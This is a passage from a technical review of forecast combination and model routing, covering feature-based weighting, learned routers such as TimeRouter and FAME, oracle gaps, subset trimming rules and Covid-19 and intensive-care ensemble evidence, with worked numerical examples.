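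Zhong removed three parts of the method one at a time. Without the penalty in the scores, QLIKE on the most volatile tenth of days rose from 0.681 to 0.740. Removing the extra weight on the stress branch or the HAR-RV minimum made almost no difference. Zhong did not test removing the similarity weights or the threshold, and did not try other caps, so the study provides no evidence on whether one or two is the right number of models.

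The comparison also lacks an equal-weighted average and dynamic model averaging, although Zhong discusses the latter as an alternative. The equal-weighted average is the more important omission because it did well at forecasting the volatility of the Dow Jones index. The blend combines several forecasts and tends to forecast high in stressed markets, and either feature could explain part of the gain without any skill in choosing models. Zhong could also have used Li and colleagues' confidence set to test whether one model would have been enough in all conditions. *Replicating Li et al. (2022)* calculates that set for the volatility of the S&P 500, with QLIKE as the loss and the previous day's VIX as the conditioning variable.

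### Statistical doubt and usefulness

A model belongs to a confidence set if the data have not shown it to be worse than the others. A model that fails this test can still improve a combination. In the utility's hot months, the regression's average squared error is lower than the network's by 1, and the standard error of that difference over one summer is about 0.46. A test between the two at the 10% level would drop the network in about 70% of summers. Yet if their errors are unrelated, an equal average of the two has an average squared error of 1.25, compared with 2 for the regression alone. With ten summers of data, the test would almost certainly drop the network, and dropping it would still raise the average squared error by 0.75.

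The opposite mistake is to keep a model that nearly duplicates another. Two models that make almost the same forecasts may both stay in the set for years, although the second adds almost nothing to an average. To judge whether a model is useful, a forecaster has to compare the combination's errors with and without it.

Zhong's rule scores each model separately, so it doesn't measure statistical uncertainty or what a model adds to the others. In stressed markets it can select both GARCH-t and FIGARCH, which are closely related. Their median losses were identical to four decimal places on low-volatility days and within 5% of each other on other days, so keeping both may add little information.

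## Routers that choose models from the input

Zhong ranks the models for each fund by their losses on that fund over the past year, so a fund with no record would have no ranking. A learned router can choose models for a new series before anyone has scored a forecast of it, because it is trained on other series. Its builder runs every model in the pool on thousands of past series, records the losses, and trains the router to predict from the features of a series which models will do well on it. The small utility could use a router trained on the records of hundreds of other utilities, if their demand behaves like its own.

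Stacking also learns from many series, but a simple stacker uses the same model weights for every series. Rules of thumb treat series differently, but people set them in advance instead of estimating them from past losses. Akinci and Martinez-Morales tested such preset rules unsuccessfully.

### Weights from the features of a series

FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 competition, is the best-known early example. Pablo Montero-Manso and three colleagues published it in 2020. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020), which adapts the method to weekly data, describes how it works:

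1. Split each past series in two and calculate 42 features from the earlier part, such as the strength of its trend and of its seasonality.
2. Fit nine simple forecasting methods to the earlier part, forecast the later part, and record each method's loss.
3. Train gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to turn the features into nine weights.
4. For a new series, calculate the features, get the weights from the trees, and average the nine forecasts.

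The trees minimise

$$\sum_n \sum_i w_i(F_n)\,L_{ni},$$

where $F_n$ holds the features of series $n$, $w_i$ is the weight on method $i$, and $L_{ni}$ is that method's loss on the series. This is the average loss of the nine methods and not the loss of their average, so it gives no credit for errors that cancel. Taken literally, it is smallest when all the weight goes to the method with the lowest expected loss for those features. In practice the trees fit the past losses only loosely, and the weights stay spread over several methods.

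Spreading the weight across several methods seems to help. According to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022), FFORMA's weighted average did significantly better than picking one method, and its error on M4's official measure was 14% lower than that of an equal average of the nine methods.

Comparing errors across thousands of series requires a common scale, since one series may count gigawatts and another cans of drink. The usual choice is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced in 2006:

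$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The numerator is the average absolute error over the $H$ forecast dates. The denominator is the average absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, on the $T$ past observations. The season length $m$ is seven for daily data with a weekly pattern, so the small utility's weekly rule is a seasonal naive forecast. If that rule missed by 2 GW on average in the past and a new model misses by 1.5 GW on average, the new model's MASE is 0.75.

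*FFORMPP* (2019) used features of each M4 series to predict the MASE of twelve models. Using only the model with the lowest predicted MASE gave an average MASE of 1.75. Taking the median forecast of the two models predicted to be best lowered this to 1.67, and using the best four lowered it to 1.57, close to FFORMA's 1.54. The features were therefore more useful for finding a few good models than the single best one. (MASE values above 1 are normal here because most M4 forecasts reach further ahead than the single season used in the denominator.)

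### Regions of competence

The best model can also change within a series. In *Online Explainable Forecasting using Regions of Competence*, Saadallah and Jakobs review methods that look for each model's region of competence, the stretches of a series on which it forecasts better than every other model in the pool. Testing every possible stretch would take too long, so researchers approximate the regions. Some methods group past stretches by shape and assign each group to the model with the lowest error on it. Others train a second model for each forecasting model to predict its error from the latest data. A third approach traces a model's loss back to the part of the input that contributed most to it.

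The forecaster compares the latest stretch of data with the stored regions and forecasts with the model whose region contains the closest match. The comparison usually relies on dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one stretch run faster or slower than another. In early June, the small utility's latest fortnight might resemble the start of last year's hot season, so the forecaster would choose the regression before it had built up a good recent record.

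The forecaster can also use these distances to choose a routing set, by ranking the models by how close their regions are to the current input and keeping the nearest few. One version first clusters the regions and avoids taking two models from the same cluster, so that the models in the set have different strengths. However, a model that was not the best on any stretch of the data has an empty region and cannot enter the set, even if it would improve the combined average.

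In *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, Medeiros and Pinto (2025) compress the models' cumulative squared errors at each date into a few numbers, find the past date whose numbers are most similar to the current ones, and use the model that did best then. If no past date is similar enough, they use the simple average. On the US survey of professional forecasters, this method beat the simple average for 12 of 14 economic variables and tied on one, but no improvement was larger than about 0.7%.

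The method also had a lower squared error than any of the 61 models on M4's hourly series, 15.2 against 16.1 for the best of them. That comparison is unfair to the competition's entrants because they had to forecast all 48 hours at once, while this method chooses a model for each hour using the errors from the hours before.

### TimeRouter

Many recent routers choose among pretrained forecasting models, which can forecast a new series without further training. *TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses four of them: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial.

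For each series, the router receives 305 numbers. They include summary statistics, a compressed copy of the recent data, compressed copies of the four models' forecasts, and each model's error in a trial forecast of the last stretch of known data. One classifier per model, built from boosted trees, estimates whether that model will have the lowest error of the four. The router rescales the four estimates to sum to one and calculates two signals. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores,

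$$m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)},$$

and the disagreement is the standard deviation of the four forecasts, relative to the scale $s$ of the series and averaged over the horizon:

$$d = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{sd}_k\!\left(\frac{F_k(h)}{s}\right),$$

where $F_k(h)$ is model $k$'s forecast for step $h$. A gate then decides between one model and an average of all four:

$$\text{forecast} = \begin{cases}\text{weighted average} & \text{if } m<0.12 \text{ or } d<0.02,\\ \text{model with the highest score} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

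In the weighted average, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its error in the trial forecast. Ning and colleagues chose the two thresholds using only training data. If the scores are 0.41, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.11, the margin is 0.08 and the router uses the average. If they are 0.52, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.10, the margin is 0.28 and the router uses the top model, unless the four forecasts are almost the same.

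The fallback for a small margin is sensible because the classifiers can't separate the leading models. The disagreement rule is less intuitive. When the forecasts nearly coincide, the choice hardly matters, but averaging also helps least. When the forecasts are far apart and the margin is large, the router relies on its classifiers and loses the possible gain from averaging.

#### Results and the gate

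Ning and colleagues tested TimeRouter on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark that Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) created for general forecasting models. It has 97 tasks from 23 datasets, covering fields such as energy, sales and transport. A model's score is the geometric mean, across the 97 tasks, of its MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. TimeRouter scored 0.6765, so its error was about 32% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. It was also 3% lower than that of Chronos-2, the best single model in the comparison, which scored 0.6978. TSOrchestra, which uses a language model to coordinate the forecasting models, scored 0.6768.

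TimeRouter's lead over TSOrchestra is 0.0003, which is too small to matter, because replacing its boosted trees with another implementation changes its score by the same amount. Using a linear classifier instead worsens the score to 0.6836, so the router needs a method that can combine features nonlinearly.

Without the gate, always using the top model would have scored about 0.6778. The gate improved the score by 0.0090 on long horizons and 0.0014 on medium ones, but worsened it by 0.0014 on short ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that disagreement is more informative at long horizons, where forecasts are less certain. Under their rule, though, more disagreement makes the fallback less likely. If the fallback helps more at long horizons, the likelier reasons are that the classifiers are less reliable there or that there is more room for averaging to improve the forecasts.

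The study doesn't report the score of the fallback average on its own, or of an equal average of the four models, so we can't tell how much of the 3% improvement over Chronos-2 comes from choosing well and how much from simply having four models to average. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) cites a review by Christoph Bergmeir and warns that studies of pretrained models often omit statistical benchmarks or implement them badly. For a router, a plain average of the models in its pool is an equally important benchmark.

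#### Smaller pools

Ning and colleagues also tested every pool of two or three models from their set of four. The table also lists the score of each single model and the average score for each pool size.

| Models in the pool | Best pool | Average of all pools of that size | Worst pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6978 | 0.7203 | 0.7502 |
| 2 | 0.6847 | 0.6918 | 0.7082 |
| 3 | 0.6807 | 0.6833 | 0.6876 |
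| 4 | 0.6765 | 0.6765 | 0.6765 |

Going from the best single model to the best pair lowers the score by 0.0131, and each further model lowers it by about 0.004. The choice of members also matters less in a larger pool, because the gap between the best and worst pools shrinks quickly. The best partner for Chronos-2 was Sundial, which had the worst score of the four on its own. PatchTST-FM was much more accurate alone but slightly less useful as a partner. This fits the earlier finding that a model's value to a group depends on what the others lack, although the difference between the two pairs is only 0.0016.

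These figures measure the size of the pool, not the width of the routing set. For any input, TimeRouter uses either one model or all of them. The best pools of two and three were also picked on the test data. The full pool has the same problem, because Ning and colleagues chose its members partly for their strong results on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard, which uses the same 97 tasks. Some of those results will have been lucky, which inflates the router's score. *TW3Cast*, a router from September 2026, avoids this by making every selection on the training data.

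TimeRouter's training data, which covered about 93 tasks, also came from earlier portions of mostly the same datasets used to test it. The test therefore measures how well it chooses models for later data from familiar sources. Its accuracy on an unfamiliar source could be lower.

#### The leaderboard since June

TimeRouter had the lowest error on the leaderboard when Ning and colleagues reported it in June 2026. By mid-September, TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model from Google, had a score of 0.6668 in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), so one new model had overtaken a router built on four older ones. A router with TimesFM-3 in its pool might do better still, but adding a better model to the pool can improve forecasts as much as improving how the router chooses.

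Fixed weights have also done well. *RacineCast-1* has no router and averages four public models with constant weights of 0.55, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. Its makers report that it ranked first on the 7 July leaderboard by average rank across the tasks.

A model's position on a leaderboard can depend heavily on whether entries are ordered by average rank or average error. In November, *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) found one entry that was 43rd by average rank and 7th by the geometric mean of MASE. EXAONE-Forecast-Agent led by the geometric mean, but the main tests could not distinguish it from 16 other entries, which included TimesFM-3 but not TimeRouter.

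### Running only the chosen models

TimeRouter requires more computation than any single model in its pool. Before it can choose, it needs a forecast and a trial forecast from each of its four models, which makes eight forecasts per series even when it uses only one. Routing itself takes 9.9 milliseconds per series, compared with 473 for MoiraiAgent, which uses a language model with three billion parameters. Neither figure includes the time taken by the forecasting models.

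A router can save computing time only if it chooses a model before the models run. *Intelligent Routing for Sparse Demand Forecasting* (Zhang, 2025) tested three such routers on daily grocery sales in which the average series had no sales on 57% of days. Each router picked one of seven models for each series. A simple rule used two features, a set of boosted trees used 34, and a neural network called InceptionTime used the raw sales history. The table shows the error for 14-day forecasts of 5,000 series that the routers had not seen, and the time needed to forecast them all.

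| Method | Error in log sales | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Croston (a method for intermittent demand) | 2.568 | 323 |
| PatchTST (a neural network) | 2.323 | 16,997 |
| Rule-based router | 2.209 | 5,639 |
| Boosted-tree router | 2.168 | 14,105 |
| InceptionTime router | 2.051 | 3,638 |

The InceptionTime router's error was 12% lower than PatchTST's, and the router took about a fifth of the time because it sent many series to faster models. It picked the most accurate of the seven models for only 43% of series. Zhang compares this with the 14% expected from random choice, but a fairer baseline would be always choosing the model that is most often the most accurate.

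The gain may be overstated, since Zhang tested only three of the seven models alone. The moving average was not one of them, even though it had looked effective in preliminary work and the rule-based router sent the most erratic series to it. The error of 2.05 is also odd. Taken literally, it means that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of nearly eight (after adding one to both forecast and actual sales), so either the models were poor or the score doesn't follow the stated formula.

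*FAME* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the router keep more than one model, up to a fixed limit. It uses a pool of ten models to forecast sales from more than 5,000 vending machines. The router's input is a "fingerprint" of each series, which includes its length, share of days without sales, volatility, seasonality, and details of the product and location.

Its training targets also differ from those of TimeRouter and Zhang's routers, which label one model as the winner and treat a close second like the worst model in the pool. FAME gives model $m$ the target

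$$q_m = \frac{e^{-\ell_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\tau}},$$

where $\ell_m$ is its loss in an earlier validation period and $\tau$ is 0.3. Two models with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 get targets of 58% and 42%, while losses of 1.0 and 2.0 give 97% and 3%. The router learns to predict these shares from the fingerprint. For each new series, it takes the two models with the largest predicted shares, drops one if its share of the pair's total is below 5%, and averages the forecasts of those that remain. The other models never run.

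| Method | Models run per series | Squared error | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, the best single model | 1 | 1.579 | 1.0 |
| Equal average | 10 | 1.566 | 16.4 |
| Weights in the style of FFORMA | 10 | 1.514 | 16.4 |
| Stacking | 10 | 1.472 | 17.0 |
| Learned mixture of all ten | 10 | 1.438 | 16.5 |
| FAME, one model | 1 | 1.421 | 1.3 |
| FAME, at most two | 1.92 | 1.384 | 2.4 |
| FAME, at most two, with a stronger cost penalty | 1.54 | 1.397 | 1.8 |

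With at most two models per series, the error was 12.4% lower than LightGBM's, using about a seventh of the computation needed to run all ten. Most of the gain came from choosing one model well. Adding the second model reduced the error by a further 2.6% but nearly doubled the computation. The equal average did badly because the pool contained some very weak models. SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, had three times LightGBM's error overall, but it was the best model for short, steady series with little seasonality. The comparison left out an average of the few best models, which would have been a harder benchmark.

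A reference method in the same study had an error of 1.326, lower than FAME's, using only one model per series. Li, Zhang and colleagues call it an oracle, but they describe it as selecting from validation results, which a forecaster would already have. If that description is right, choosing the model with the best validation results for each series would beat the router, and the router would be useful mainly for series without such results.

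Routing before the models run also makes it practical to include a model that needs a lot of compute and use it only for some series. When Li, Zhang and colleagues added Chronos, a predecessor of Chronos-2, to the pool for a public dataset of Walmart sales, the router used it for 8.6% of series. Total absolute error fell from 23.4% to 23.0% of sales.

A forecaster can also reduce computation by using smaller models. Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, trained small models that each specialise in one data frequency, such as hourly or monthly. On a new dataset, they either picked the specialist that did best in a validation period or averaged several. For models with nine million parameters, the relative MASE was 0.893 with one specialist and 0.887 with an average. They doubt this gain is worth the extra computation.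 Averaging general-purpose models that differed only in their random starting points was little better than using one of them.

### Changing the weights within a forecast

Synapse (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) needs no training and can change the models' weights at every step of the forecast horizon. It starts by weighting each model in inverse proportion to its recent loss, measured on the whole predicted distribution, and mixes the models' distributions using those weights.

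No outcomes are available beyond the forecast origin, so Synapse updates its weights using the median of its own forecast instead. It scores every model against that median, drops the oldest entry from the record, recalculates the weights and moves to the next step. A model whose forecast is close to the median therefore gains weight. If three equally weighted models forecast 60, 61 and 66 GW and demand turns out to be 66 GW, the most accurate model loses weight for the next hour because its forecast was furthest from the median. Das and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards consensus.

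Synapse scored 0.719 on GIFT-Eval with six pretrained models, compared with 0.728 for the best single model, Moirai2, and 0.762 for the median of the six. Half the models in the pool were older and much weaker, which hurt the median. Mixing the six distributions with equal, fixed weights scored 0.738, so changing the weights helped. Synapse's advantage over single models came from medium and long horizons, while Moirai2 was slightly better at short ones.

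Das and colleagues also calculated the choices of an oracle that picks the best model at every step. In transport and web data, the oracle switched models at about half of all steps, which they take as evidence that no fixed choice can be good enough. Synapse gave its largest weight to the oracle's choice 24% of the time, compared with 17% for a random guess among six models.

### Why an oracle gap can be out of reach

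Frequent switching by an oracle is weak evidence for routing, because luck alone produces it. Suppose two models have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. Neither is ever better than the other on average, yet the closer one changes at half of all steps. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, an oracle that always picks the closer forecast has an expected squared error of

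$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If two models each have an error of 1 and their errors are unrelated, an oracle that always picks the closer forecast has an error of 0.36. No router could capture this 64% reduction, because nothing known in advance indicates which model will be closer. An equal average of the two forecasts has an error of 0.50 and doesn't require predicting which will be closer. When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the oracle's error is still 28% lower than either model's, but the average's is only 5% lower.

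Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, draw the same distinction for routers that choose a language model to answer each question. They separate the gain of an oracle that knows which answers are correct, the largest gain possible with the information available before the choice, and the gain that a trained router actually achieves. In terms of forecasting losses, if $Z$ is what the router can see,

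$$E\big[\min_i L_i\big] \;\le\; E\big[\min_i E(L_i \mid Z)\big] \;\le\; \min_i E(L_i).$$

The left side is the oracle's loss, the middle is the best possible router's, and the right side is the best fixed model's. For the small utility, the best fixed model has an average squared error of 3.00 over the year, and a router that picks one model based on the season has 1.33. If the errors are normal and independent, an oracle that picks the closest forecast each day has about 0.47. The season-based router achieves two-thirds of the oracle's improvement over the best fixed model, and a router would need better information than the season to improve further. A trained router can do worse than the best fixed model if it learns the wrong pattern.

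Shihab and colleagues tested eight small language models on four benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the last two columns show how much of the oracle gap the best router closed.

| Benchmark | Best fixed model | Oracle | Gap (points) | Best router's gain (points) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
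| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 65.7 | 93.7 | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 66.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 60.7 | 91.3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

Guessing probably accounts for part of these gaps. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options, and if eight models guessed independently, at least one would be right 90% of the time. An oracle gets credit for these lucky guesses, even though no router could predict which model would make them. GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so guessing explains little of its gap, but the best router closed no more of the gap there than on the multiple-choice tests.

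The samples were small, with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark. Shihab and colleagues calculated confidence intervals that account for choosing the best of several routers after seeing the results. For a family of three routers and the eight fixed models, the interval for the gain started at zero on every benchmark and reached 12 to 21 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no gain to a large one. The intervals for the part of the gap that the family did not capture were all above zero.

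The questions may contain useful information even if these routers perform poorly, since a better router might find it. The routers in the table also had to choose before receiving any answers, just as Zhang's routers and FAME choose before receiving any forecasts. TimeRouter has more information because it receives all four forecasts, but it has to run every model to get them.

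## How many forecasters to keep

A router can use one model, a few or the whole pool. The best number depends partly on how often the router misjudges current conditions. Suppose a forecaster has three unbiased models whose average squared errors differ between calm and stressed periods.

| Model | Calm (80% of dates) | Stress (20% of dates) | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
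| B | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.80 |

A forecaster who keeps one model throughout should choose B. A router that uses A in calm periods and C in stressed ones would have an error of 1.2 if it always recognised the regime. Each misreading adds 2 on a calm date and 4 on a stressed one. If the router misreads each regime with probability $q$, its expected error is

$$0.8(1+2q) + 0.2(2+4q) = 1.2 + 2.4q.$$

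A wider routing set would average A and B in calm periods and B and C in stressed ones. The benefit of averaging depends on the correlation between the models' errors, so the table gives two cases.

| Policy | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| B on all dates | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Routing to A or C | $1.20 + 2.40q$ | $1.20 + 2.40q$ |
| Routing to A and B, or to B and C | $1.12 + 0.87q$ | $1.42 + 1.09q$ |
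| Average of all three on all dates | 1.41 | 1.96 |

With a correlation of 0.5, routing to a pair beats routing to a single model at every value of $q$. The average of all three overtakes the pairs only when $q$ reaches about 0.33. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging cancels much less error, and routing to a single model is best while $q$ is below about 0.17. The pairs are best from there to about 0.37, and beyond that B alone wins. (Averaging A and B on all dates would do slightly better than B alone, at 1.79.)

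Forecasters usually misread a regime just after it changes, rather than at random times. Suppose calm spells last 80 days, stressed spells last 20, and the forecaster recognises each change a fixed number of days late. With a correlation of 0.9, a single routed model is best if the delay is six days or less, and the pairs are best if it is one to two weeks. With a correlation of 0.5, the pairs are best for any delay up to 13 days.

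B belongs in both pairs, although it is not the best model in either regime. It is never the worst either, so when B is included, misreading the regime increases error much less. When the router is right, adding B in an equal average helps only if B's error is less than 1.70 times the best model's at a correlation of 0.5, or 1.11 times at 0.9. In calm periods B's error is 1.4 times A's, so adding B helps at 0.5 but hurts at 0.9. In stressed periods it is 1.75 times C's, slightly too large even at 0.5.

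### Why each extra model adds less

If $k$ models each have a squared error of 1, and the errors of every two models have correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their equal average is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

The first term is the error that the models share, which averaging cannot remove. The second term shrinks as models are added, quickly at first. Averaging two models removes half of it, five removes 80% and ten removes 90%. These shares are the same for every correlation, but the second term is smaller when the correlation is higher. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of models would reduce the error by only 10%. TimeRouter's pool showed similar diminishing returns, with the second model improving the score about three times as much as the third or fourth.

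Real models differ in accuracy, and the larger the set, the closer a new member must come to the accuracy of the existing ones. Suppose the new model has squared error $r$ and the same correlation with each of the $k$ others. Adding it to the equal average lowers the error only if

$$r + 2k\rho\sqrt r < (2k+1)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The table gives the largest value of $r$ that meets this condition.

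| Models already in the set | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.09 | 1.01 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding a model whose squared error is 30% higher than the others' improves a set of one or two models but makes a set of five worse.

Estimated weights avoid this problem, because a weak model can get a small weight. However, each extra weight adds estimation error. By Elliott and Liao's formula for that error, the best number of equally accurate models to combine, with weights estimated from $T$ past errors, is about

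$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{T(1-\rho)}{\rho}}.$$

With 100 past errors, the number of models to keep is ten at a correlation of 0.5 and three at 0.9. With only 20 errors from the current regime, it falls to about four at 0.5 and at most two at 0.9. Equal weights would be better in this idealised case, where the models are equally good, but a forecaster who estimates weights does not know that they are.

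### Trimming and subset selection

The simplest way to trim a pool is to rank its members and average the top few. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) argued for well-chosen groups of three to six experts. The published paper, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), used simulations and 90 archival data sets, and found that groups of five knowledgeable judges were accurate in a wide range of settings. Averaging five equally good judges captures most of the benefit of averaging, and a group that size limits the harm from a mistake in the ranking. However, models fitted to the same data may make more similar errors than these human judges did.

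Larger groups have also done well. In an early study described in the review by Wang and colleagues, adding methods to a simple average made it more accurate and less sensitive to the choice of methods. The two findings are compatible, because extra members help when they are nearly as good as the existing ones.

Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, treat using one model and using all of them as the two ends of a single range. Their rule, called forecast islands, picks a point on that range for each series. It sorts the models from best to worst by a measure such as error on held-out data, then cuts the list at the first unusually large gap. A gap is unusually large if it reaches

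$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the gaps examined so far. If six models have errors of 1.00, 1.02, 1.05, 1.06, 1.30 and 1.33, the rule keeps the first four.

The rule was tested on 2,426 series from a forecasting competition, US inventory statistics, a British manufacturer and an American supermarket chain, using up to 30 versions of exponential smoothing. In various conditions, it did at least as well as keeping a fixed quarter or half of the models, and better than using one model or all of them. The rule doesn't account for how similar the models are, so it keeps near-duplicates that have equally good records.

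Wang, Kang and Li, in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, add diversity to the criterion. In their example, four models forecast −5, 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 0. The three most accurate forecasts average 2.33, whereas −5, 1 and 4 average exactly 0, so the best set of three includes the least accurate forecast. Their algorithm first drops models with unusually erratic errors. It then removes models one at a time to minimise

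$$\frac1M\sum_i \text{MSE}_i - \kappa\,\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j} \text{MSEC}_{ij},$$

where $M$ is the number of models left, $\text{MSE}_i$ is the average squared error of model $i$, and $\text{MSEC}_{ij}$ is the average squared difference between two models' forecasts. With $\kappa=1$, this is exactly the squared error of the equal average, by the ambiguity decomposition. A lower $\kappa$ gives less credit for past disagreement, which may not help again.

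The test covered 103,826 series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions, again with exponential smoothing models. The average MASE was 1.570 without trimming, 1.519 with trimming by accuracy alone and 1.518 with the full algorithm. Trimming by diversity alone raised it to 1.749, presumably because many of the forecasts that differed most from the others were inaccurate. On the M3 series, though, trimming by accuracy raised the error from 1.387 to 1.401.

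The researchers suggest ignoring diversity when the second sum, including its factor of $1/M^2$, is less than a fifth of the models' average squared error, and using the full algorithm when it is more than half. This ratio is the share of the average squared error that cancels when the models are combined. For a large pool of equally good models, it is about $1-\rho$, so the thresholds correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.5. Even in the quarter of series with the highest ratios, the full algorithm beat accuracy-based trimming on only 50.5% of the series where the two chose different sets.

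A regression can choose the members jointly. Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, start with LASSO, which chooses the weights $\beta_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \Big(y_t - \sum_i \beta_i f_{it}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. It also shrinks the others towards zero, when the weights on forecasts of the same quantity should instead be shrunk towards equality. A second step therefore does this for the surviving forecasters, or simply gives them equal weights.

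The two-step method was tested on 23 forecasters in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, who predicted euro-area growth about a year ahead. The forecasters were chosen again each quarter, using at most the previous 20 quarters of data. From late 2000 to the end of 2016, the method kept about three forecasters at a time and had a root mean squared error of 1.40, compared with 1.50 for the average of all 23. LASSO without the second step kept nearly as many forecasters but had an error of 1.52, so a small set helped only when its members had equal weights.

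This evidence is only suggestive, because the improvement over the simple average was not statistically significant (p = 0.15) and Diebold and Shin set the penalty after seeing which value worked best over the whole period. The best individual forecaster also had an error of 1.40, but nobody could have identified that person in advance. Diebold and Shin then tried simpler rules that average a small subset of forecasters directly, with no penalty to choose, and these did about as well as the best individual.

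### The ten best Covid-19 models against the whole pool

During the pandemic, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether to use all the models or only the best recent ones. One combination took the equally weighted median of every model submitted. The main alternative kept the ten models with the lowest relative loss over the previous 12 weeks and took a weighted median. Model $m$ had the weight

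$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta R_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta R_j}},$$

where $R_m$ is its recent loss divided by that of a simple baseline. The researchers re-estimated $\theta$ every week. A value of zero gives the ten models equal weights, and a large value gives nearly all the weight to the leader. The loss, called the weighted interval score, measures the accuracy of a whole set of forecast quantiles.

Selecting and weighting the models improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths in the development period, which ended in April 2021. Ray and colleagues then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The ten-model combination still forecast deaths better than the median of all the models, in nearly every week, but it forecast cases worse.

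The difference probably comes from how long accurate models stayed accurate. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so models could use them to anticipate a turn in deaths, and a few did this reliably. No comparable signal was available for cases. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it predicted continued growth as the wave receded, and had the worst score. The weighted combination was increasing that model's weight just as its accuracy fell sharply. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave in January 2022.

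Choosing new members each week did not prevent this. Over the study, 31 different models entered the top ten for cases and 34 for deaths. Ray and colleagues also calculated which weights would have been best each week, and these were only weakly related from one week to the next.

Limiting the weight on any one model improved forecasts of cases. The best limits were around 0.2 or 0.3, and the Hub adopted 0.3 in January 2022. With a limit of 0.3, at least four models must share the weight. A limit of 0.1, which gives all ten models equal weights, was too strict for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues compared the limits on past data, so this result is weaker evidence than the test on new forecasts.

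In Europe, the ten-model combination did worse than the median of all the models for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so some countries had forecasts from only a few of the top ten models overall. Ray and colleagues suggest choosing the weights separately for each group of countries that the same models cover.

The two combinations differ in both the number of models and their weighting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping ten models. In a later test on US deaths, Arnold and colleagues found no significant difference between combining all the models and combining the ten best. Using the median also protected the full pool from bad forecasts. Removing outliers beforehand would have been risky, because at times only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth.

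### Different models for different variables

The most detailed recent evidence on how many forecasters to keep comes from intensive care. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) uses 14 models and five patient databases to forecast 94 variables over the next 24 hours, including heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses. The models range from copying the last recorded value to large pretrained forecasting models. Even the densest database contains fewer than a fifth of the possible hourly values.

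The table shows each method's average reduction in squared error on new patients across the five databases, compared with the single model that did best on validation data. That model was the same neural network in every database.

| Method | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Best model for each variable | 3.8% |
| Equal average of all 14 | 4.8% |
| Equal average of the five best overall | 4.9% |
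| Equal average of the five best for each variable | 7.0% |
| One set of fitted weights for all variables | 7.1% |
| All 14, weighted by rank for each variable | 7.9% |
| Fitted weights for each variable | 8.7% |

Choosing one winner for each variable achieved less than half of the best method's gain. Choosing five models for each variable, instead of the same five for all, added 2.1 percentage points. Weighting those five by rank (1 for the best, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, then rescaled) added only 0.2, so the choice of models mattered much more than their weights. Rank weighting did make a large set workable, because the weakest of the 14 models got very little weight.

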